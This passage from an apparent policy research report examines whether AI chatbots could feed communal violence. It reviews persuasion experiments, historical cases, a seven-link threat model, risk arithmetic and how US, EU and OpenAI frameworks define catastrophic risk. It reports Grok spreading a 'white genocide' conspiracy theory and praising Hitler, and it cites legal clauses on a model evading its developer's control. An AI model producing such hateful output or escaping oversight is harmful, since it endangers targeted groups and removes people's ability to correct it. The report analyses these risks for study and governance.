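Chatbots can also make people less hostile. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an experiment with a final sample of 679 American Democrats. Some spent ten minutes interviewing a chatbot that played a Republican, while others argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs or played Space Invaders. Those who had talked to the artificial Republican felt warmer towards real ones, but the researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so we know little about how long the warmth lasted.

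What the chatbot says matters too. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) compared chatbots that met people's partisan expectations with chatbots that defied them. Polarisation fell when a chatbot from a person's own side disagreed with them or one from the other side agreed. The study most relevant to communal violence is *GroupEnvoy* (2026), which found that an AI system that helped to run discussions between ethnic groups in Afghanistan reduced anxiety and prejudice towards the other groups.

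Chatbots can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Bobek and colleagues cite experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, among others, in which personalised conversations with an AI substantially reduced such belief. So a chatbot could probably talk some people out of the "white genocide" conspiracy theory that Grok was spreading in May.

Researchers designed most of these chatbots to have a good effect, and people at home may prefer one that agrees with them. Grok's everyday use as a fact-checker is a more realistic test, and the results are mixed. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 17.8 per cent of requests were for Grok to verify something. Its median response time across all requests was under three minutes, while the median helpful Community Note appeared 21 hours after the original post. But users typically waited about five hours before asking Grok, and few other people saw the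 answer. Another study that Bobek and colleagues cite found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5 per cent of the time.

Chatbots could still reduce communal hostility overall. During the Indian kidnapping panic, a parent who doubted a WhatsApp warning could ask only neighbours who had seen the same warning. A chatbot that reliably answered that there was no evidence of a gang would have been an improvement. Correlated outputs would be an advantage here, because every worried parent would get the same calm answer. But one bad edit to the chatbot could make all those answers confirm the rumour.

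### Private answers and public crowds

No one appears to have traced communal violence to chatbot answers. The published accounts of the Grok episodes do not mention any resulting attack. The experiments measured opinions, petitions, warmth, prejudice or, in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), willingness to help immigrants. None measured violence or support for violence against another group.

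There is evidence that chatbots sometimes give biased or hateful answers, can change opinions, and can get people to do small, lawful things. There is no evidence for the remaining steps to an attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because such a link would be hard to find. Investigators would need the attackers' chat histories, and the conversation that mattered might have been between a chatbot and an attacker's friend.

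A private chatbot answer is also poorly suited to starting a riot, because it does not show the user that his neighbours are ready to act. It might lower his threshold for joining, but he would still have to see the crowd, and the answer reaches no one else unless he passes it on. A WhatsApp video, by contrast, comes from someone he knows, often in a group where he can watch others react. A chatbot could still help start a riot if it wrongly told people that a crowd was already gathering, which is a plausible error for a system that draws on live posts.

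Private conversations are better suited than a public feed to shifting attitudes slowly. They are more persuasive than a written message, and nobody else is present to object. Outsiders also cannot see them, so a hostile bias could last longer.

Grok's replies on X are public, but they seem to be a weak social signal. Migliarini and colleagues found that within the same conversation, a tweet from Grok received about 37 per cent fewer replies and 8 per cent fewer likes than one from a person. Readers presumably also know that Grok cannot physically join them in any action. Other users' reactions to Grok may matter more. After xAI fixed the July fault, some users called for "MechaHitler" to come back, and a reader who agreed with its posts could reasonably count those users as people who shared his views.

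Private answers could affect a crowd indirectly if many people received the same one. If two neighbours each asked a chatbot about a rumour and read that it was true, each might take the other's opinion as independent confirmation, even though both opinions came from the same model. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

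## Building a threat model from the cases

The cases range from a genocide in which RTLM urged listeners to kill, to chatbot faults that led to no known violence. The table compares them on the conditions that seem most likely to matter.

| Case | How extreme the content was | Who organised the violence | Earlier conflict | Police or army | How people learned that others would act | Evidence that content caused violence |
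|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | Open calls to exterminate | Government, army, militias | Civil war since 1990 | Took part in the killing | Radio, recruiters at the door | Good, with wide margins |
| Germany, 2015–2019 | Mostly mild hostility | Mostly unknown | Dispute over refugees | No known part | Possibly Facebook | Fairly good for minor attacks |
| India, 2017–2018 | False warnings, some with instructions | Nobody, crowds formed on the spot | Distrust of strangers | Often late or outnumbered | Neighbours, the crowd itself | Fairly good for the rumour, weak for WhatsApp's share |
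| Myanmar, 2017 | Mixed, some open incitement | Army | Decades of persecution | Did most of the killing | Soldiers' appeals to civilians | Weak |
| Ethiopia, 2021 | Calls for murder with a home address | Unknown | Civil war | Unknown | Unknown | Untested in court |
| Britain, 2024 | False claims, hostile images, some incitement | Local people and online groups | Deprivation, distrust of police | Tried to stop it | Closed chat groups, news of other riots | Weak |
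| Grok, 2025 | From odd remarks to praise of Hitler | No known violence | Varied by user | None | None | None |
| Ujjain, 2026 | Calls to gather, alleged AI fakes | Local protesters | Dispute over a mosque | One side of the clash | WhatsApp groups, visible crowds | Weak |

Every violent case followed an existing dispute, war or fear of outsiders. In most, people also had a way to learn that others were about to act, such as a recruiter, a WhatsApp group or the sight of a crowd. This second condition is easy to overlook because it has little to do with how hateful the content is, and even a polite message can give a time and a place.

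Other features vary much more. The violence did not require a central organiser, since nobody planned the lynchings in India. It did not require a lie either, since the excavators in Ujjain were real.

The army did much of the killing only in Rwanda and Myanmar, the two cases with thousands of deaths. Both also had open incitement and a long history of violence, so comparing the cases can't show which of the three factors mattered most. The best evidence about mild content comes from Germany, where most attacks only damaged property. There is no good evidence in any of the cases that mild content alone caused a massacre.

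### From output to outbreak

For the aggregate pathway, the cases suggest a threat model with seven links: output, exposure, belief or permission, local mobilisation, failure of protection, violence and spread. Permission means that someone who already hates a group comes to think other people will approve of an attack, or at least tolerate it.

| Link | What researchers could measure | Safeguard |
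|---|---|---|
| Output | Share of outputs hostile to a group, and how far their errors correlate | Review of changes to models and prompts |
| Exposure | People reached per district per week, including by word of mouth | Forwarding limits, ranking that doesn't reward anger |
| Belief or permission | What people believe about the group, and what they think their neighbours would accept | Fast corrections, condemnation by trusted local leaders |
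| Local mobilisation | Posts that name a time and place, people travelling there | Removal of calls to attack, mediation |
| Failure of protection | Police response times, arrests after earlier attacks | Early deployment, prosecution of officials who stand aside |
| Violence | Attacks, injuries and deaths, including weeks with none | Shelter and evacuation for the people targeted |
| Spread | New outbreaks nearby in the following days | Police reserves in neighbouring areas |

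At the first link, testing components one at a time can miss faults that arise only when they interact. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that most audits examine either a model alone or a finished product from the outside, and so overlook how prompts, filters, retrieved data and user settings affect one another. In their example, a worker tells a company chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and after several steps that each look reasonable, the system files a formal report of a mental health crisis.

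Grok's fault in July 2025 was similar. The instruction to match the tone of a thread did the most damage where the thread was already hateful, so a test with polite questions could have missed it. But Neumann and Singh write about chains of software and the companies that run them, so their argument covers only the first step, in which software produces an answer. They say little about what people do after reading it.

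At the third link, what people think their neighbours would tolerate may matter more than what they believe themselves. Attitudes to refugees hardly changed after Germany's deletion law, although attacks appear to have fallen, and the chatbots that collected petition signatures got them mainly from people who already agreed. If that pattern holds for violence, surveys should measure both. Corrections would also be a weaker safeguard than they seem, because a man who wants to attack his neighbours needs to think he will get away with it, whether or not he believes a particular rumour.

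That makes the fifth link, failure of protection, especially important. The evidence from India comes from state assembly elections between 1962 and 2000 that were so close that chance largely decided the winner. Nellis, Weaver and Rosenzweig (2016), in *Do Parties Matter for Ethnic Violence?*, found that narrow victories by Congress party candidates reduced Hindu–Muslim rioting. They calculated that India would have had 11 per cent more riots if Congress had lost every close race. They think the victories reduced rioting because Congress politicians needed Muslim votes and feared that riots would polarise the electorate.

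An earlier version of the research suggests that politicians affected the size of riots more than their number. According to Quartz's *There are fewer Hindu-Muslim riots when the Congress is in power*, that version's simulation had about 10 per cent more riots but 46 per cent more casualties. Neither result isolates the effect of the police, but politicians probably influenced riots through them, since state governments control the police in most of India, though not in Delhi. In The Business Standard's *Why India’s Muslims are in grave danger*, an interview about the 2020 Delhi riots, the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney describes police failing to come when Muslims asked for help and Hindu mobs then attacking freely.

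For the last link, research on African battles suggests how to define a wave of violence. *A scaling theory of armed conflict avalanches* (2020) joins battles into one "avalanche" if they occurred within 140 kilometres and 128 days of each other. *Emergent regularities and scaling in armed conflict data* (2019) explains the size of these avalanches with a model in which fighting spreads to new places and grows in each one. A wave of riots can become deadly in the same two ways, and each calls for a different response. However, mobs differ from armed groups, and 128 days is far too long a window for riots, which may be over in a week.

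### Putting numbers on the links

A common way to quantify AI risks is to multiply the frequency of starting events, the probability that the whole sequence follows, and the harm if it does. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimating the risk without AI first, then how much AI adds. Where data are missing, experts give a most likely value and a range for each step. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws repeatedly from these ranges to produce a spread of possible results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks and uses estimates from nine experts of AI's contribution in one scenario.

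Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, and the aggregate pathway is one of these. The launch of a cyberattack gives the method a clear starting event, but there may be no single post that starts a riot. One way around this is to define the starting event as a week in which hostile content passes some level in a tense district, rather than as a post. The baseline would then be similar weeks with little AI-made content.

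The links also depend on one another, so multiplying their average probabilities is misleading. Suppose that exposure, permission, mobilisation and failure of protection each have a one in ten chance in an ordinary district. The chance of all four is then one in 10,000. Now suppose that one district in 100 has a hardline local government that spreads the content itself and holds back the police, so each link there has a one in two chance. Across all districts, the average probability of each link rises only from 10 to 10.4 per cent, but the average chance of the whole chain rises about sevenfold, to roughly one in 1,400. About 86 per cent of that risk is in the hardline districts.

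Myanmar was an extreme case of this because the same army ran the hidden Facebook pages and commanded the soldiers. Multiplying average probabilities would have badly understated the danger there.

With so little data, rough bands are more sensible than exact percentages. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places very different threats on one grid of likelihood and impact. Even a band such as "between one in ten and one in a hundred" lets people see which link they disagree about.

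### Larger outbreaks or more of them

Outbreaks differ enormously in how many people they kill, so the harm term can't be a single number. Suppose that a country has 100 fatal outbreaks a year and that their death tolls follow a Pareto distribution, in which most events are small and a few are huge. If the minimum is one death and the exponent is α, the probability that an outbreak kills at least x people is x^(−α). With an exponent of 1.5, the expected number of outbreaks a year that kill 50 or more is

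100 × 50^(−1.5) ≈ 0.28

or about one every three and a half years.

If hostile content causes 2 per cent more outbreaks of the same kind, the number of large outbreaks per year rises by about 0.006, or one extra every 177 years. If the content instead lowers the exponent to 1.3, so that more outbreaks grow very large, the number rises to about 0.62 per year. An observer might not notice much difference in the typical outbreak, because the median toll would rise only from 1.6 deaths to 1.7.

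The comparison is a little unfair, because 2 per cent is a small change and a fall from 1.5 to 1.3 is a big one. The lower exponent raises the average toll from 3 deaths to about 4.3, and total deaths by 44 per cent. A 44 per cent increase in the number of outbreaks would add as many deaths but produce only 0.41 large outbreaks a year. Outbreaks that kill 500 or more would be more than twice as common with the lower exponent as with the 44 per cent increase in outbreaks.

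How content makes outbreaks larger also matters. If it adds 2 per cent to every death toll, the number of outbreaks that kill 50 or more people rises by 3 per cent, hardly more than the 2 per cent rise from having 2 per cent more outbreaks. Content has a much bigger effect when it helps a few outbreaks run out of control, for example by bringing in reinforcements, keeping the police away or setting off attacks in the next town. A safeguard that stops a small riot from growing could therefore be worth more than one that prevents a few small riots.

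Some evidence supports treating the start of violence and its growth as separate problems. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and could reproduce the range of war sizes only by letting the intensity of fighting change during a war. In civil wars, a tenfold rise in deaths from one year to the next was about as likely as a tenfold fall. They also cite earlier research in which the factors linked to the outbreak of civil wars poorly predicted how deadly the wars became. Findings from yearly data on wars may not apply to a three-day riot, but they are a warning that a study of what starts riots may reveal little about what turns them into massacres.

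### Do real death tolls look like this?

The exponent of 1.5 is a convenient assumption, and the evidence for it comes mostly from other kinds of violence. Many researchers instead report the exponent for the density of the distribution, which is higher by one, so the 1.5 used in the calculation above corresponds to 2.5 in their papers.

A power law with a density exponent near 2.5 comes up often in research on deaths per event. Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, describe a 2005 theory that predicts this exponent when armed groups keep merging and breaking up. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) gives 2.4 for terrorist attacks that killed at least ten people. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) defends the theory for events within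 wars, but accepts that a power law sometimes fits poorly.

The most relevant test was inconclusive. *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* reports that data on the Rwandan genocide and on communal conflict in Indonesia could not distinguish between different distributions. It concludes that an exponent of about 2.5 is reliable for modern guerrilla-style wars but does not seem to extend well to other conflicts.

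Killings of civilians vary even more. *Forecasting the Risk of Extreme Massacres in Syria* (Scharpf, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) reports that they followed a power law, the family of distributions that includes the Pareto, in only 24 of 49 civil conflict settings. India was among the other 25. The fitted exponents were 1.84 for Bosnia and 3.72 for Syria. These appear to equal 0.84 and 2.72 on the scale used here, judging by how quickly the forecast probabilities for Syria fall. With Bosnia's exponent, 100 fatal outbreaks a year would include nearly four that killed 50 or more people. With Syria's, there would be one that large about every 400 years. However, the Syrian curve fits only days with at least 45 deaths in a province, so applying it to small riots is questionable.

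Choosing the wrong data can distort the result further. In *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016) found density exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 for wars and other armed conflicts. That is about 0.6 on the scale used here, and a Pareto distribution with that exponent has no finite average. But they fitted only conflicts with more than 1,000 deaths, and a whole war is a very different unit from a riot.

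Actual riots are usually much less deadly. According to *Geographical Isolation as a Driver of Political Violence in African Cities* (2024), riots in Africa between 2000 and 2022 killed an average of 0.586 people each, which means many killed nobody. The calculation is consistent with this average because it counts only fatal outbreaks. If fatal riots in Africa averaged three deaths, about one riot in five would have been fatal.

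The Indian lynchings fit less well. The 23 fatal incidents reported by the BBC killed 31 people, or 1.3 each, less than half the average that the assumption implies. This is probably in part because there were few possible victims. Thousands of people surrounded the council office at Rainpada, but only five strangers were inside. A crowd of the same size outside a minority neighbourhood could kill far more people, so the exponent depends partly on where the targets live, which is unrelated to the content.

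The figure of 0.28 is therefore too uncertain to use in a real risk estimate. The relative effect of a lower exponent is more reliable. In a Pareto distribution with a minimum of one death, lowering the exponent by 0.2 multiplies the number of outbreaks that kill 50 or more by 2.2, whatever the starting exponent. It is unknown whether hostile content ever changes the exponent by that much, and none of the case studies measured this effect.

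### Few events, and chosen with hindsight

Tail events are too rare for researchers to detect such a change quickly. If the exponent fell to 1.3, the expected number of large outbreaks in a decade would roughly double, to about six. But even if the true rate stayed at 0.28 a year, a decade would contain six or more about 7 per cent of the time, so after ten years researchers could still mistake a doubling of the risk for chance.

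Real cases are just as scarce. UCDP's *Hindus (India)*, an entry in a database of organised violence, shows that after 1992 fighting between Hindus and Muslims was deadly enough to count as an active conflict only in 2002, 2013 and 2020. The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015) put new mass-killing episodes worldwide at one or more a year. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) warns that with so few large events, fitting the wrong curve can severely underestimate the risk.

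Hindsight is a more serious problem for the chain itself. Murray and colleagues distinguish fault trees, which start from a bad outcome and work backwards to its causes, from event trees, which start from an initial event and follow its possible consequences. The cases here form a fault tree. All but one entered the comparison because violence or serious unrest had happened and someone then looked for the posts. To estimate how often hostile content leads to violence, researchers would need to build an event tree by listing every surge of such content in a country over several years and counting how many led to attacks.

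A list of past trouble spots would be a poor substitute for a threat model. In *Ethnic Conflicts and Civic Life*, Varshney (2002) went through every day's Times of India from 1950 to 1995 and found that villages accounted for less than 4 per cent of deaths in Hindu–Muslim riots. Anyone who had used those figures to predict mob violence in 2018 would have watched the big cities and missed hamlets like Rainpada. Long periods of calm can mislead too. The state of Gujarat had few or no riots in 25 of the 46 years, yet it had the highest rate of riot deaths per urban resident, because violence became extreme very quickly when it broke out.

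### The same content, no violence

Existing prejudice could produce most of this pattern even without the content. Researchers used the hills in Rwanda and the internet outages in Germany to help separate the effects of content from those of prejudice, but nothing comparable exists for Myanmar, Britain or Ujjain. Those three cases can therefore suggest links in the causal chain but cannot confirm them.

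Places with plenty of hostile content but no violence are the other obvious challenge. Almost all the Indian communities that the kidnapping rumours reached had no deaths, and most German towns went years without an attack on refugees. In Varshney's figures, eight cities with about 5 per cent of India's population had 45.5 per cent of its deaths in Hindu–Muslim riots. By his strictest definition (at least ten riots and 50 deaths, spread over at least five five-year periods), 82 per cent of urban India was not prone to riots.

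The calm cities had the same national politicians and disputes as the violent ones. Varshney concludes that researchers should look for local institutions that allow communities to settle conflicts peacefully. He found no relationship between a city's literacy rate and its tendency to riot, which is weak evidence against the idea that better education alone would prevent this kind of violence. But he did not measure exposure to hostile content, so the calm cities may also have had fewer inflammatory speeches and pamphlets.

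Between 1989 and 1993, the campaign over the mosque in Ayodhya brought violence even to Kerala, Orissa and Rajasthan, where Hindus and Muslims normally lived peacefully. A strong enough national campaign can apparently overcome the local conditions that prevent violence in ordinary years. This is consistent with content and local conditions both contributing to violence, but it is equally consistent with a political campaign that caused the violence through rallies and party workers.

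The model predicts violence only where every link holds, so places that stayed calm despite hostile content are consistent with it. But they show that content alone is a very poor warning sign. A platform that alerted the police to a possible riot at every surge of hostility would raise so many false alarms that they would soon stop listening.

### What would refute the model

The chain can explain after the fact why any town stayed calm, because some link will always seem to have been missing. To be testable, it has to identify dangerous places in advance. Researchers could score districts on existing hostility, weak policing and the presence of groups able to organise an attack, then compare high-scoring districts that received a lot of hostile content with those that received little. If both had the same amount of violence, after allowing for spillover, the content would not be contributing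 to it and the model would be wrong.

To rule out a 10 per cent effect with 95 per cent confidence, such a study would need enough low-exposure weeks to expect about 400 incidents in them. At Germany's average of one incident per municipality every 149 weeks, that means about 60,000 municipality-weeks. Müller and Schwarz had 313 weeks with outages. Tail events are far too rare to study this way, so any refutation is much more likely to come from studies of minor attacks or of a single link.

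If removing only open calls to violence reduced attacks as much as removing both those and milder hostility, that would refute the aggregate pathway but not the case against incitement. The danger would then lie in a small number of serious posts, which ordinary moderation can in principle find one at a time. Neither German study separates the effects of open calls to violence from those of milder hostility, because an outage cuts off everything and the deletion law changed several kinds of content at once.

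For AI systems, the belief or permission link is the easiest to test. It would be unethical to give thousands of people a chatbot biased against a minority for a year, but a company could compare its users before and after an accidental change to its chatbot, or run a trial of a chatbot designed to reduce hostility. If months of regular use didn't change people's views of the group or their sense of what their neighbours would tolerate, and the study was large enough to detect a small shift, the threat model would no longer include slow persuasion by chatbots.

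## What laws and company frameworks count as catastrophic

Catastrophic-risk frameworks are laws and company policies that define which severe AI harms developers have a special duty to foresee or report. California, New York, the European Union and OpenAI all have one. The frameworks differ in how many people must be harmed, what the AI must have done and how closely it must be connected to the harm. For example, they would determine whether developers had this duty if one AI system had contributed a tenth of the violence over kidnapping rumours in India in 2017 and 2018, and another had contributed a tenth of the killing in Myanmar in 2017.

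### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of these things:

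- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Bias, manipulation and incitement are not on the list. The law also excludes information that people could find in a similar form somewhere other than an AI model.

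The law has a single-incident rule, which requires the harm to come from one incident. Under the most natural reading, one attack that kills 60 people could count as catastrophic, but twenty separate attacks that kill three people each could not. The law does not define "incident" or "materially contribute", so another reading is possible. If one faulty update to a model led to all twenty attacks, a lawyer could argue that the update was the incident and the attacks were the harm arising from it.

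A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. These incidents include any harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. Even a single injury counts if it results from loss of control of the model, or from someone stealing or altering its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

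New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. The version the governor signed in December 2025 had a higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

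The amended text published by the New York State Senate copies California's threshold, single-incident rule, causes and exclusions almost word for word. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but neither state's definition restricts where the victims are, so deaths in Asia could in principle count.

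New York's Act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or "factor" was responsible for the harm. This clause is especially relevant to communal violence, because a developer accused of contributing to a riot could blame the rioters, the police and decades of prejudice, and would often be largely right.

New York's law penalizes developers for failing to publish or report what it requires, making misleading statements, or breaking their own frameworks. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Contributing to a catastrophe is not in itself a violation. The definition of catastrophic risk mostly determines what a developer has to write about.

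Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on problems such as bias and discrimination. A chatbot that treated Muslims unfairly might break one of those laws whether or not its answers could add up to a massacre.

California's annual review of its legal definitions also does not have to cover "catastrophic risk". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". In New York, the new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the state's Act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

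### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's safety chapter in full.

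The code became more important in August 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties behind it. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus, a recent amendment to the Act, did not change this date. The amendment did delay the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

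The code names four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. Each developer must also identify other risks for itself. The code sets no minimum death toll and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

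For each of these four risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities. It then decides in advance which safeguards each tier requires. If it cannot show that the risk is acceptable, it must not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk.

To find other risks, the developer starts with a broad list of possible threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include discrimination and "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". The developer then considers possible sources of each risk, including discriminatory bias, the number of people using the model and the vulnerability of the social environment. A developer that followed these steps seriously could easily describe a path from many small content harms to rare violent events.

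But a risk on the list counts as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The first condition is hard for these harms to meet, because a model does not need advanced abilities to repeat a rumour about kidnappers or to give slightly hostile answers about immigrants. An older model could do more damage than a more advanced one if it had more users. The code lists growing with a model's reach and setting off chain reactions only as contributing characteristics of a risk, which cannot replace the essential ones.

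The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That would make it even easier for a developer to leave out slow, low-skill harms. But an exceptionally persuasive model might create a frontier-specific risk because of its advanced abilities.

The code's incident-reporting rules are much broader. A developer must file a report within 10 days of learning, or suspecting with reasonable likelihood, that its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a person's death. For serious harm to someone's health, the limit is 15 days. A single death must be reported whether or not the model used an advanced capability.

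These reports are also better suited to harm that builds up gradually. The developer must trace the chain of events, describe the outputs that contributed and include any related patterns it has detected, such as near misses. It may cover several similar incidents in one report if they happen close together. To find incidents, it should check police reports, media reports and social media.

A report feeds into the next risk assessment, which could lead to new safeguards, but it does not automatically force a company to withdraw a model. Monitoring under the code is still developing. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting where the AI Office discussed how to use information about models' real-world use and behaviour to assess systemic risks. This information would be more useful than pre-release testing for harms that appear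 only across millions of conversations.

### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk category under its policy on dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of that policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, removed persuasion and did not move it to the "research categories", which cover risks that OpenAI thinks need more work before it can track them.

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal pathway to severe harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it in the same way without frontier AI. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or have no feasible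 way to repair it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not explain which ones persuasion failed to meet. It added that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor people's use of released models for violations.

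*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, finds only one technical reason for excluding persuasion, which is that it is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Whether this holds for communal violence depends on which outcome OpenAI has in mind, since a shift in attitudes is slow and perhaps reversible, but deaths in a riot are irreversible.

The requirement that harm be "net new" seems at least as hard to meet. Rwanda and Myanmar had mass killings without generative AI, so an AI system that contributed to another one would not produce a new kind of outcome. The harm might still qualify if the system let a small group do cheaply what previously took an army's propaganda staff, because OpenAI's criterion includes the scale, the actor and the cost. Measurement is also a problem, because researchers can test whether a chatbot changes opinions or collects signatures, but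 nobody has a test that predicts violence.

Persuasion partly returned in 2026 under the name harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU code, lists it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other "coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion". A biased chatbot that isn't part of a campaign would not obviously fit this category.

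The same document sets three tiers of capability for each of the other categories but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for a harm that depends on how people use a model, but it means that no test score for manipulation would stop a release.

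This appears to conflict with the EU code, which allows a developer to omit tiers only for risks other than the four it lists. But the public document is a summary, and OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail.

The threshold in OpenAI's new document closely follows California's. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI doesn't list serious injuries, but it introduces these figures with "including", so it may consider other harms too.

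The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside the new document, and OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after a model called Astra neared the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold, and linked to its 2025 update of the framework. Concern about cyberattacks, rather than persuasion, prompted the revision.

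### A change in behaviour without a change in ability

In the Grok faults of 2025, the chatbot's answers changed because its instructions had changed, not because it had become more capable. This kind of change fits poorly into frameworks that classify models by what they can do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to an update only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. An instruction that made a chatbot slightly hostile to a minority would have no plausible chance of reaching one. California requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but leaves each large developer to describe how it decides what is substantial.

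California's rule on reporting unauthorised changes also leaves out changes to a system prompt, such as the one somebody made to Grok's in May 2025. The rule covers tampering with a model's weights, and the prompt is not part of them. Even if a similar change led to a death, the developer would not have to report it under that clause.

The EU code covers behaviour more fully. Developers must include the system prompt in their model reports to the AI Office, and their risk tiers can reflect a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. A new model also cannot qualify for lighter treatment as "similarly safe" if the developer knows of a change in its tendencies that could materially increase the risk. These rules would not have guaranteed an early warning about Grok's July fault, which lasted only 16 hours, but they would make a lasting bias harder to overlook.

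### Testing the definitions on India and Myanmar

The comparison depends on what contributing a tenth of the violence means. If the attributable share is a tenth, about three of the 33 people in Saldanha and colleagues' count for India would have lived without the AI system. But the system could have contributed to many more than three deaths, for example by adding a few people to every mob, most of which would have killed anyway. In Myanmar, where at least 10,000 people died, a tenth would be at least 1,000 deaths.

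The table assumes that both systems were advanced enough for the frameworks to cover them.

| Clause | India, 2017–2018 | Myanmar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: more than 50 dead or seriously injured | Possibly, if injuries from all the attacks count together | Yes |
| California and New York: single incident | Probably not | Depends on whether the whole operation is one incident |
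| California and New York: listed cause | No | Almost certainly not |
| California and New York: not already public | Doubtful, since the rumours were circulating | Doubtful, since the claims were years old |
| EU code: harmful manipulation | Only if somebody ran a campaign | Yes for the army's hidden pages, probably not for ordinary posts |
| EU code: other systemic risk | For the developer to judge, but unlikely | For the developer to judge, but unlikely |
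| EU code: report of a death | Possibly | Possibly |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: harmful manipulation | Only if somebody ran a campaign | Yes for the army's pages, but with no tier |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: severe harm in a tracked category | No | Possibly severe enough, but no matching category |

The 33 deaths in the Indian case are too few to meet the American laws' thresholds, even if the AI contributed to all of them. Counting serious injuries might bring the total above 50, but the attacks happened in many states over a year and a half, and the one at Rainpada killed five people. The attacks could meet the single-incident requirement only if a court treated something the model did, such as a faulty update, as the incident that led to them all.

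It is unclear how many incidents the Myanmar killings count as, though their size is not in doubt. The army's operation followed one set of attacks and had one commander, so it could count as a single incident. If each village counts separately, 10,000 deaths across 392 destroyed villages is an average of about 26 per village, although some massacres may well have killed more than 50 people. If only the tenth of deaths attributable to the AI counted, the average would be between two and three.

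Removing the single-incident rule would not bring either case under the California or New York definition, because neither case involves a cause that the definitions list. The AI did not help make a listed type of weapon, it did not evade anyone's control, and people did the killing.

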